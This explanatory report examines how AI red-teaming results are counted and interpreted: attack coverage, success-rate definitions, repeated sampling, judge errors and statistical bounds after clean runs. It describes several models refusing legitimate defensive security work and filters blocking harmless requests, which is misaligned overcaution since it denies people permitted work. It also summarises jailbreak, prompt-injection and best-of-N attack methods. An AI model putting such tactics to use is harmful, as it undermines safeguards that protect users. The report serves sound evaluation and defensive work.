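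The automated search also found little that was new. It tried many disguises, formats and languages, but the researchers noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the literature or on the internet. Newer programs are more inventive. OpenAI's researchers report in *GPT-Red* that their attacking model produced at least one attack that was novel when it appeared, and that its attempts varied a lot even within one scenario. They judged the variety by inspection, and they acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that the model missed.

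Automated methods vary widely in breadth. In *OpenRT* (2026), their diversity scores ranged from below 0.001 to 0.820. One method with a low score of 0.174 succeeded in 97.5% of its attacks on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, while a high-diversity method succeeded in only 11.0%. A high success rate can therefore mean that a program found one effective attack and kept repeating it. Such a result is important for fixing that weakness, but it reveals little about the rest of the system.

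A method designed to find varied attacks won't necessarily find them either. Rainbow Teaming searches for attacks that are effective and diverse, yet in the *OpenRT* tests it produced nearly identical prompts for different requests. Programs that learn from their own successes may also try a narrower range of attacks over time, so *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the variety of attacks alongside the success rate.

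Without complete cost figures, nobody can say which method finds more flaws per dollar. The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* offered $20,000 in prizes, but that figure leaves out the organizers' time. In the older exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts or computing, and none gave a complete figure. A cheap program may also become expensive if specialists have to check thousands of its results.

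People who know a language, a profession or a kind of crime can find a new family of attack, and a program can then try it across other harms, languages and interfaces. Few companies employ all the people this requires. Microsoft acknowledges in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team can supply all the necessary specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge. It has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists to join its tests. That should help, but a reader of a system card still needs to know whether a Hindi speaker tested that product.

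### When new findings become rare

If the email assistant's testers find twelve new problems in their first week and only two in their second, there may be few problems left to find, or the testers may just be running out of ideas.

Ecologists have a similar difficulty when they want to know how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. One method, which Alan Turing helped develop, estimates the chance that the next report will reveal a new problem by dividing the number of problems seen exactly once by the total number of reports. If customers send in 200 reports and ten problems appear only once, that chance is about 10/200, or 5%. The reasoning is that if many problems have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

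Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use this figure to help decide when software is ready for release. They stress that its meaning depends on who supplied the reports. The figure can estimate what the next customer will encounter if the reports came from ordinary customers, but if they came from an attacking program, it estimates only what that program would find next. If everyone typed in English, the 5% doesn't apply to people using Spanish. It also doesn't apply to a determined attacker, who deliberately looks for what ordinary customers rarely encounter.

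The records also have to preserve repeats. If they list each problem only once, every problem looks as if it was found once, and the estimate comes out at 100%. Testers who submit the same easy trick fifty times cause the opposite error, because they increase the total without adding new problems and make the search look nearly complete.

The estimate is cautious only on average. In one simulation by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was too low in 43% of the samples, so a company that tests only once can't assume its estimate is high enough.

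To interpret a falling rate of new problems, the company can change the search by bringing in new testers, another language or an unfamiliar family of attack. If new problems start appearing again, the old testers had exhausted their approach while problems remained. If few appear after several such changes, the falling rate is better evidence that few remain, at least in the areas the company tried.

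### Attack families kept out of development

Developers train and adjust safeguards using attacks they already know. If they then test with the same attacks, a good result may show only that the safeguard works against those attacks. To find out whether it works against other kinds, they need to hold back some families of attack until the safeguard is finished.

Kaur recommends reporting the gap between the success rates of known and held-back attack families. If 2% of attacks from known families succeed against the email assistant but 20% of those from held-back families do, the 2% is a poor guide to what an inventive attacker could achieve. Holding back individual prompts is not enough, because a new prompt from a known family may differ from the old ones by only a few words.

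*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to test with a single family of attacks. The researchers attacked several safeguards with two kinds of automated search. One repeatedly altered and recombined prompts (a genetic search), and the other used a language model to write the attacks.

| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
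| Guard | 3% | 19% |
| Prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |

Someone who used only the genetic search would have thought the guard nearly unbeatable. The language model got past it about six times as often, despite typically making 24 tries per goal to the genetic search's 720. That difference in effort may explain why the language model did so badly against the other safeguard, so we can't tell from the table which safeguard is better overall. But the table does show why a report of a 3% success rate needs to name the attack family used.

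A held-back family is no longer useful as a test once developers use it to repair the product. With five families, the company might use three during development and save two for the final test. If it then retrains the assistant on those two, it needs a new family to test the next version. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep such test material under controlled access, which would also stop developers from looking at it early.

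### What the report should list

A reader can judge the coverage of an exercise if the report contains the following:

- the harms, attack families, languages, media, conversation lengths, tools and user groups that the company considered, and who drew up the list
- the number of attempts and successes for each harm, broken down by the other dimensions, with the zeros left in
- how many attempts were variations of the same prompt
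- which attempts came from people and which from programs, with the time and money spent on each
- when each new problem appeared, and how often testers found it again
- which attack families the developers held back
- which areas the company knowingly left untested, and why

Some researchers already publish part of this. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026), each subject area has 120 scenarios, of which 20% are single messages, 60% are longer exchanges and 20% are complex campaigns with several steps. That is only 24 complex campaigns per area, so readers can be more careful about conclusions that depend on them.

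The last item on the list, any significant risk areas the testers knowingly didn't probe, is the easiest to provide and perhaps the most useful. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports include it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), for example, states that its attacking model wasn't explicitly trained or tested for languages other than English, though some of its attacks came out in other languages anyway. From this, readers know not to assume that the results also hold for Hindi.

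A published list of gaps is more useful to customers than to attackers, who can find out in a minute whether a product behaves worse in Hindi. Most customers will never check. A company may still have a fair reason to delay publishing details of an unusual weakness, since they could show attackers where to look. The reason for a gap also matters. If the product does not accept voice, there was nothing to test, but if none of the testers spoke Spanish, Spanish-speaking customers are using a product nobody has checked in their language.

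## How was a successful attack defined and counted?

Companies usually summarize the results as an attack success rate. Despite its name, this is usually the share of attack goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Testers may have tried for each goal once or hundreds of times, so if the company behind the email assistant reports a rate of 8%, readers can't tell from the number alone whether a scammer who keeps trying would probably fail or almost certainly succeed.

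In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues ask when it makes sense to compare two such rates. They start from a formal threat model with three parts, written *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*):

- *s* is the success criterion. It takes a request and the system's reply, and gives 1 if the reply is the behavior the testers are looking for and 0 if it isn't. For the email assistant, *s* might be 1 only if the reply is a letter that a scammer could send without rewriting it.
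- *D* is the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how common each one is. A scammer might mostly want fake bank notices and occasionally a fake job offer.
- *C* is the conditions, including the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

Given a rule for counting tries, the true success rate, *a*, is the probability that an attack under conditions *C* meets criterion *s* for a goal picked at random from *D*. Testers can't observe *a* directly, so they use a list of prompts in place of *D* and a judge in place of *s*, and treat the rate they measure as an estimate of *a*.

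Two measured attack success rates are comparable if the true rates behind them are the same kind of quantity and the measured rates are valid measurements of the true ones. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first requirement conceptual coherence. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail it, however many patients it enrolled. The measurements aren't valid if the judge makes many mistakes or the prompts aren't requests for anything harmful.

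### Four success rates from the same attempts

Suppose testers ask the email assistant for 100 different scam letters and try the same ten disguises on each request. Seventy requests never succeed, 20 succeed with one disguise, eight with five, and two with all ten. That makes 80 successes in 1,000 attempts. If the best disguise works on 14 requests, the company can choose among four success rates:

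| What the company counts | Rate | Attacker it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 8% | Someone who tries once and gives up |
| Requests that succeed at least once in ten tries | 30% | A patient scammer who knows a good letter when it appears |
| Requests that succeed with the best single disguise | 14% | Someone who copies one disguise from a forum |
| Requests that succeed in all ten tries | 2% | Someone who needs every try to work |

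*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the strictest of these rules, counting an attack as successful only if every try succeeds, to identify attacks that work reliably. Extra tries can only lower the success rate under this rule, whereas they can only raise it when one success is enough. The 14% is probably a little too high, because the testers chose the best disguise using the same requests on which they reported results. They should test that disguise on new requests before publishing the figure.

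Any of the four can be a fair answer to some question, but researchers have mistakenly compared one with another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 replies per goal, used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and judged only that reply. For the established attack, they generated one reply per goal. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A weak attack can therefore have a high success rate with that many tries, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

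One study tested how much repetition achieves by itself, using 160 prompts from another study on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. It left the prompts undisguised, set the model's output to be highly random, and collected 50 replies to each prompt. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31% for a single undisguised try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with many of the other methods below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, and results for a model from 2023 are no guide to current ones. Anyone who gives a new attack 50 tries per goal should also report the success rate from repeating the undisguised prompt 50 times.

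### From one try to a thousand

The formula with 392 tries works for a single prompt, but it can't convert an average one-try success rate across prompts into a rate for many tries. Suppose 100 prompts have an average success rate of 1% per try. If each prompt has a 1% chance, 392 tries at each will succeed on about 98 of them. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, 392 tries at each will succeed on just one.

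To predict the result of many tries, testers therefore need to know how the chance of success varies between requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attack each prompt 100 times and fit a curve called a Beta distribution to the chances of success. Under their model, the share of goals an attacker hasn't achieved after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where α comes from the fitted curve. If α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many tries reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value.

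The predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes each prompt's true chance of success equals its success rate in the first 100 tries, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method goes wrong because it treats a prompt that failed 100 times as if it could never succeed.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for the other. Their method assumes that tries are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures or lose their accounts partway through.

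Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports such figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate at the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The success rate reported for this one model could therefore be 0% or 78.6%, depending on the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

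### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with a fair rule for counting tries, somebody or something has to decide whether each one succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the result, in the simple case of one try per goal:

*expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge labels as successes.

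Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two email assistants, so *a* = 0.5 for both. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first assistant's replies, so the expected rate is 0.46. It has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second assistant's replies, so the expected rate is 0.60. The second assistant looks much less safe, although the two are equally safe and the judge is 80% accurate on both.

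A judge can easily be more accurate on one system's replies than on another's. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, two judges frequently mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. One judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other put it at 64% and 36%. A company that compares systems should therefore publish the judge's error rates for each system, and for each attack method if it compares those.

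If the company knows the error rates, it can calculate the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the reported rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. For the two assistants, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, along with a confidence interval. It also points out that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. The second assistant's judge, for example, would report 30% if no attack had succeeded and 90% if all had.

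*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. If the company set a limit of 5% in advance, the equivalent limit for this judge's reports is 33% (0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05). Both methods require people to label a sample of replies so that the company can estimate how often the judge is wrong.

*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that process audio, compared its judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe replies but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, a true positive rate of about 0.98 and a false positive rate of about 0.14. It therefore flagged 45% of the sample as unsafe, compared with 37% according to the human labels. If only 1% of replies had been unsafe, a judge with the same error rates would have flagged about 14.5%.

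When a harm is very rare, most of the conversations that even an excellent judge flags are false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. Among 100,000 conversations, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The reported rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged conversations are harmless. The correction doesn't help much. If the company estimates the FPR at 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is below zero. The company would do better to have people read all 1,089 flagged conversations, though they would still miss the ten harmful ones among the almost 99,000 that the judge passed.

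Repeated tries also make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 tries is again 98%. The system could then appear to fail on nearly every goal without producing anything harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. On one small model, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generates many replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful.

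This was a harsh test, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged. Obvious refusals, which any judge would get right, were mostly missing, so accuracy across all replies should be higher. But flagged replies are exactly what a success rate counts. By the paper's own counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives the share as 78%, apparently because it swapped the two percentages.)

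### Prompts that don't ask for anything forbidden

A test whose prompts are harmless is invalid even if the judge identifies compliance perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 prompts from a study that meant each one to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the prompts "succeeded" on the first try without any disguise. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

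A later check compared the ten prompts about political activities with the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. Complying would have been a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two. Many prompts asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without giving any details of the campaign. A model that answered yes and asked for more information hadn't yet written any of the requested material. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

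This is one team's reading of ten prompts, and others might classify the seven borderline ones differently. But even if all seven were violations, two of the ten prompts didn't test the policy. Anyone can check a published test set this way in an afternoon by reading the prompts alongside the policy and asking what a fully compliant answer would contain.

Differences in prompt difficulty also make it hard for companies to compare harms. If 40% of fraud prompts succeed and 10% of weapons prompts do, the system may be worse at resisting fraud, or the fraud prompts may be milder. The comparison is more meaningful if both sets are sampled from real user requests, because the rates then show how often each kind of harmful request succeeds in use.

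Systems sometimes need to be tested with different prompts. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs the same definition of toxicity in English and French but different prompts in each language.

### Comparing three models under five voting rules

A recent comparison of three Anthropic models shows how much a ranking can depend on how attacks are judged. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two kinds of automated attack on each model, using 7,826 harmful requests. A scoring program picked out apparent successes, and five language models, each from a different company, then voted on each one. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful, but also published the results for the other possible voting rules.

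| Model | At least 1 vote | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of the other two models depends on how many votes the rule requires. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if the rule requires three or more. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand, so it is unclear which rule is most accurate. Even a unanimous panel could be wrong, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost completely and still contradicted the human labels.

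Franco read some of the unanimous cases. About a fifth of the replies in them opened with a refusal or a warning, but most of these went on to provide what the attacker wanted. A judge who read only the first few lines would have counted these replies as failed attacks. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's higher rate.

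Opus 4.8 also replied more often than Fable 5, in 91.0% of attempts compared with 56.1%. One attack, which repeatedly rewrites its prompt in response to the model's replies, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Among attempts that got a reply, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%, so Fable 5's advantage against this attack came mostly from not replying. The other attack, a single persuasive message, succeeded in 3.1% of attempts that got a reply from Opus 4.8 and 0.7% of those that got one from Fable 5, so reply rates can't explain the difference there.

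For someone worried about misuse, the success rate over all attempts is still the better measure, because an attacker gets no help when the model doesn't reply. But failing to reply is a problem if the model is equally unhelpful to people with legitimate requests.

### Severity and refusals of legitimate requests

A plain success rate counts a vague paragraph about fraud the same as a finished scam letter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a more detailed method for fraud tests, which grades each reply on whether someone could use it directly in a fraud and whether it gathered information better than a basic web search would. Law-enforcement experts helped write the grading rules, and AISI ran more than 20,000 such evaluations on 14 models. With similar grades, the company behind the email assistant could report separately how often scammers got a letter they could send and how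 often they got only general advice.

In computer security, the severity of an answer also depends on what the user asked for, since defenders and attackers use many of the same tools. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells this kind of testing, scores both. Graders first score the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look malicious. They then score the reply by how much the user would still have to supply to cause harm. Together, the scores determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. If a model provides a working scanner for security flaws, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target.

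In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. A model with downloadable weights had the highest violation rate, at 44% of prompts. Every leading closed model was under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need expert testing, but a gap between 44% and under 1% is too large to dismiss unless the judge treated the models very differently. The figures below 1% are less reliable, since a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report a violation rate of about 1% for a model with no violations. Each prompt was a single message, so the results don't show how the models would handle an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. Oathout and colleagues warn of this tactic and recommend scoring the conversation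 as a whole. The headline percentages also count every violation equally, so readers can't tell from them how many were critical.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades the jailbreak itself. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
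- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers could discover it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have been severe then, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner detects it. A severity rating therefore needs a date. Because the levels rise steeply, a company should also publish the number of findings at each level, since an average could hide one critical jailbreak among many trivial ones.

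A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Scale AI therefore counts refusal of a legitimate request as a failure, and writes four versions of each topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. In an earlier study of 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defense competition, Scale found that leading models tend to refuse authorized defensive work when the request is worded like an attack.

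Wording can also make a model too permissive. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request but accepted another that asked for the same actions with a different introduction. Models that rely on such cues may refuse honest defenders over poor wording and help attackers who phrase their requests well.

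Some unnecessary refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 block certain harmless security requests as a "safety margin", which the company made larger than for earlier models so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. This may be worthwhile, but readers need both error rates to judge it. Suppose an update to the email assistant cuts successful scam requests from 8% to 2%, while refusals of genuine payment reminders rise from 1% to 20%. If the company published only the first change, readers would not know that the update had also made the assistant less useful for legitimate work.

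### When a success rate isn't needed

Chouldechova and colleagues think the purpose of red teaming is sometimes to provide an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can behave in a certain way, rather than a measurement. For example, if testers can reproduce a mail leak, the company should fix the flaw whether the attack works 3% or 8% of the time.

A company needs an attack success rate if it claims that its new assistant is safer than the old one, that a repair made leaks less common, or that the risk is below a stated limit. To show only that a leak is possible, it needs one real example. A person should read the whole reply and confirm that the email belongs to an actual customer, because language models can invent convincing emails and an automated judge may count one as a leak.

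## What does it show when testers find little or nothing?

A test that finds few or no problems is hard to interpret because an unsafe email assistant can pass it as well as a safe one. To judge the result, readers need to know how often an unsafe system would have passed.

### What zero failures rules out

Suppose testers make 520 attempts to get mail out of the assistant, as many as AdvBench has prompts, and none succeeds. Suppose also that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of causing a leak. A single attempt then causes no leak with probability 1 − *p*, and for *n* attempts:

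*chance of a clean run = (1 − p)^n*

If *p* were 1%, the chance of 520 clean attempts would be 0.99^520, or about 0.5%. That would be extraordinary luck, so the testers can rule out a leak rate of 1% with some confidence. To find the highest rate they can't rule out, they decide how much luck they are willing to believe in, usually 5%, and solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 520 attempts this gives 0.57%, or about one leak in 174 attempts. A quicker way to estimate *p* is 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Here 3/520 is 0.58%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Kaur wants companies to publish the bound with every clean result, since they already have the data to calculate it.

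The bound's 95% confidence means that a system with a leak rate above 0.57% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand. The bound doesn't apply to attackers if the test attempts don't resemble theirs.

A leak rate well below 0.57% can still do a lot of damage. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the testers have a 59% chance (0.999^520) of finding nothing in 520 attempts. But if people make a million such requests, about 1,000 of them will cause a leak. The testers would need 2,995 attempts to bring the chance of missing this flaw below 5%.

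### Common failures and rare ones

The bound shows which rates remain possible. Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's mind, using a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the result.

Suppose a company fears that its assistant leaks in 1% of attempts but hopes the rate is only 0.5%. The chance of seeing no leaks in 520 attempts is 0.54% if the rate is 1%, and 7.4% if it is 0.5%. Seeing no leaks is therefore 13.7 times as likely under the lower rate, so the company should multiply its odds in favor of that rate by 13.7. If it started at even odds, it should now be about 93% sure that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%.

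The same 520 attempts do much less when the feared failure is rarer:

| Feared rate | Chance of a clean run at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Factor in favor of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54% | 7.4% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.30 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 |

In the last row, a company that started at even odds ends up about 51% sure. The testers would probably find nothing under either hypothesis, so that result barely changes the odds.

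These factors depend on which hypotheses the company compares. If it had compared 1% with 0.01%, the clean run would have favored the lower rate by a factor of 177. But no choice of comparison would make the clean run strong evidence in the last row, because even a perfect assistant, which always passes, is only 1.05 times as likely to pass as one that leaks in 0.01% of attempts.

Kaur turns the calculation around to find how many clean attempts a company needs. For a feared rate *p* and a hoped-for rate of half that, the number is roughly 2/*p* times the natural logarithm of the factor. The exact figures are:

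| What the company wants | Attempts needed at 1% | Attempts needed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Double the odds in favor of the lower rate | 138 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance of missing the feared rate | 299 | 29,956 |
| Multiply the odds by 10 | 458 | 46,049 |
| Multiply the odds by 100 | 915 | 92,097 |

How large a factor the company needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe assistant is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before the test, the company should release the assistant only when the odds favor the lower rate by at least 100 to 1. That takes 915 clean attempts for a failure at the 1% level, which many companies could run in an afternoon, and about a hundred times as many for one at the 0.01% level.

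Kaur assumes that no test can realistically include more than 100,000 independent attempts. Under that limit, a test that finds no failures can't even double the odds that the model is safe if the feared failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Nobody has good figures on how often models help with biological weapons, for example, but Kaur argues that if the rate is that low, companies should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other evidence. The limit may seem low now that attack programs are cheap to run, but additional attempts help only if they are independent, which they aren't when a program repeats the same trick a million times.

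A company can also count a more common event in place of the failure it fears. If the assistant reveals the subject line of a private email ten times as often as it leaks a whole email, testers need about a tenth as many attempts to detect a subject-line leak as a whole-email leak. The company then has to show that the two kinds of leak are correlated.

Kaur's comparison between a clean run and a single failure needs some care. It measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. If the company fears a leak rate of 1%, 520 attempts with no leaks provide 3.8 bits of evidence for the safer hypothesis, and 520 attempts with one leak provide 2.8. Both results favor the safer hypothesis because an assistant that leaks 1% of the time should leak about five times in 520 attempts. One leak counts against the system only if the feared rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger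 evidence than a clean run only if that rate is below about 0.13%.

Finding no difference between two versions of a product is often an even weaker result than finding no failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 attempts on each version. With 520 on each, they would detect it only about 23% of the time. A company that made 520 attempts before an update and 520 after it could easily miss a halving or doubling of the failure rate.

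### When 500 attempts are only a few trials

All these figures assume independent attempts. If the 520 prompts came from 20 templates with 26 variations each, and all variations of a template succeed or fail together, the testers have made only 20 independent trials. Zero failures in 20 trials gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, about 24 times the original bound.

Real prompts are rarely that repetitive, but related prompts still make a clean run easier to get by luck. In the earlier coverage example, a modest correlation cut 600 prompts to the equivalent of 176. With the same correlation, a clean run of 520 would be equivalent to about 153 independent attempts, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur describes this substitution as a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

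Results with a few failures have the same problem. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. If the prompts were independent, the true share of such prompts probably lies between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful.

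Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate of harmful responses. If a prompt was counted when any of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic mentioned that in one of the four cases the model went wrong in about half of the samples. Responses to the same prompt therefore tended to fail together, and treating all 1,640 as independent would have overstated the evidence.

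Independence is hardest to judge when a skilled person does the testing. An expert who makes a hundred attempts on the email assistant plans each one using what they learned from the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To get a second trial, somebody else has to start from the beginning without seeing the first expert's notes. For an automated attacker, a fresh run with a different random seed would be enough. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favor by counting linked attempts separately.

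The company's ten testers spent two weeks trying to make the assistant leak mail. If they worked separately, they completed ten trials, and the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Up to about a quarter of similar testers might therefore succeed in two weeks. If the true figure is 5%, there is a 60% chance that all ten would fail, but about 50 of 1,000 equally capable attackers would get the mail if each spent two weeks on it. If the ten testers shared their notes and divided up the tasks, their work was closer to a single trial, and one trial without a leak rules out almost nothing by this formula.

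Finding nothing in two weeks of teamwork is usually stronger evidence of safety than finding nothing with one prompt, because a team is much more likely to find a flaw that exists. The rule of three doesn't account for this difference because it uses only the number of trials. To account for it, the company has to know how good its testers are at finding flaws.

### Would the testers have found it?

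A company can measure how often its red-teaming procedure finds a real leak by including positive controls, which are assistants with a known leak, as long as the testers don't know which assistants those are. It also needs to know how often the same procedure reports a leak in an acceptable assistant, perhaps because the judge makes a mistake or the testers find something too minor to matter.

Suppose testers report a problem in 90% of flawed assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. They then report nothing for 10% of flawed assistants and 90% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that an assistant is acceptable by 90/10, or 9. This is log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of evidence.

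One such campaign is worth as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts aimed at a failure with a feared rate of 0.1%. If a second, independent campaign also finds nothing, the combined factor is 81. Skilled testing can therefore provide evidence about rare failures that a benchmark can't, but only if it separates flawed systems from acceptable ones:

| Reports a problem in flawed systems | Reports a problem in acceptable systems | Factor when it finds nothing | Bits |
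|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the arithmetic, and they don't describe any real procedure. (A caption in the paper gives the difference between a good campaign and a poor one as two orders of magnitude, but by the paper's own figures one good campaign is worth between five and six poor ones.) If a company publishes only the 90% in the left-hand column, readers can't tell which row applies.

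Both rates are hard to estimate. To learn how often testers find a flaw, the company needs flawed systems that resemble the one it is worried about. A leak that engineers planted may be easier or harder to find than an unintended one. The company also needs many such systems. If testers catch the flaw in nine out of ten, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, finding nothing favors an acceptable system by a factor of only 2, compared with 9 at the measured 90%.

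The rate of false reports is even harder to estimate, because the company needs systems it already knows are acceptable, and if it could identify those easily it wouldn't need the test. Kaur suggests using an upper limit instead. If the company can show that the procedure reports problems in no more than 30% of acceptable systems, the factor is at least 7. In this example, a threefold error in the rate of false reports affects the factor much less than a poor estimate of the catch rate does, so a company with a small budget should probably spend it on more positive controls.

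The catch rate can also be used to adjust the bound from the rule of three. If the judge has only a 50% chance of noticing each leak, 520 clean attempts rule out leak rates above about 1.15%, twice the original bound.

### Hours needed to break a safeguard

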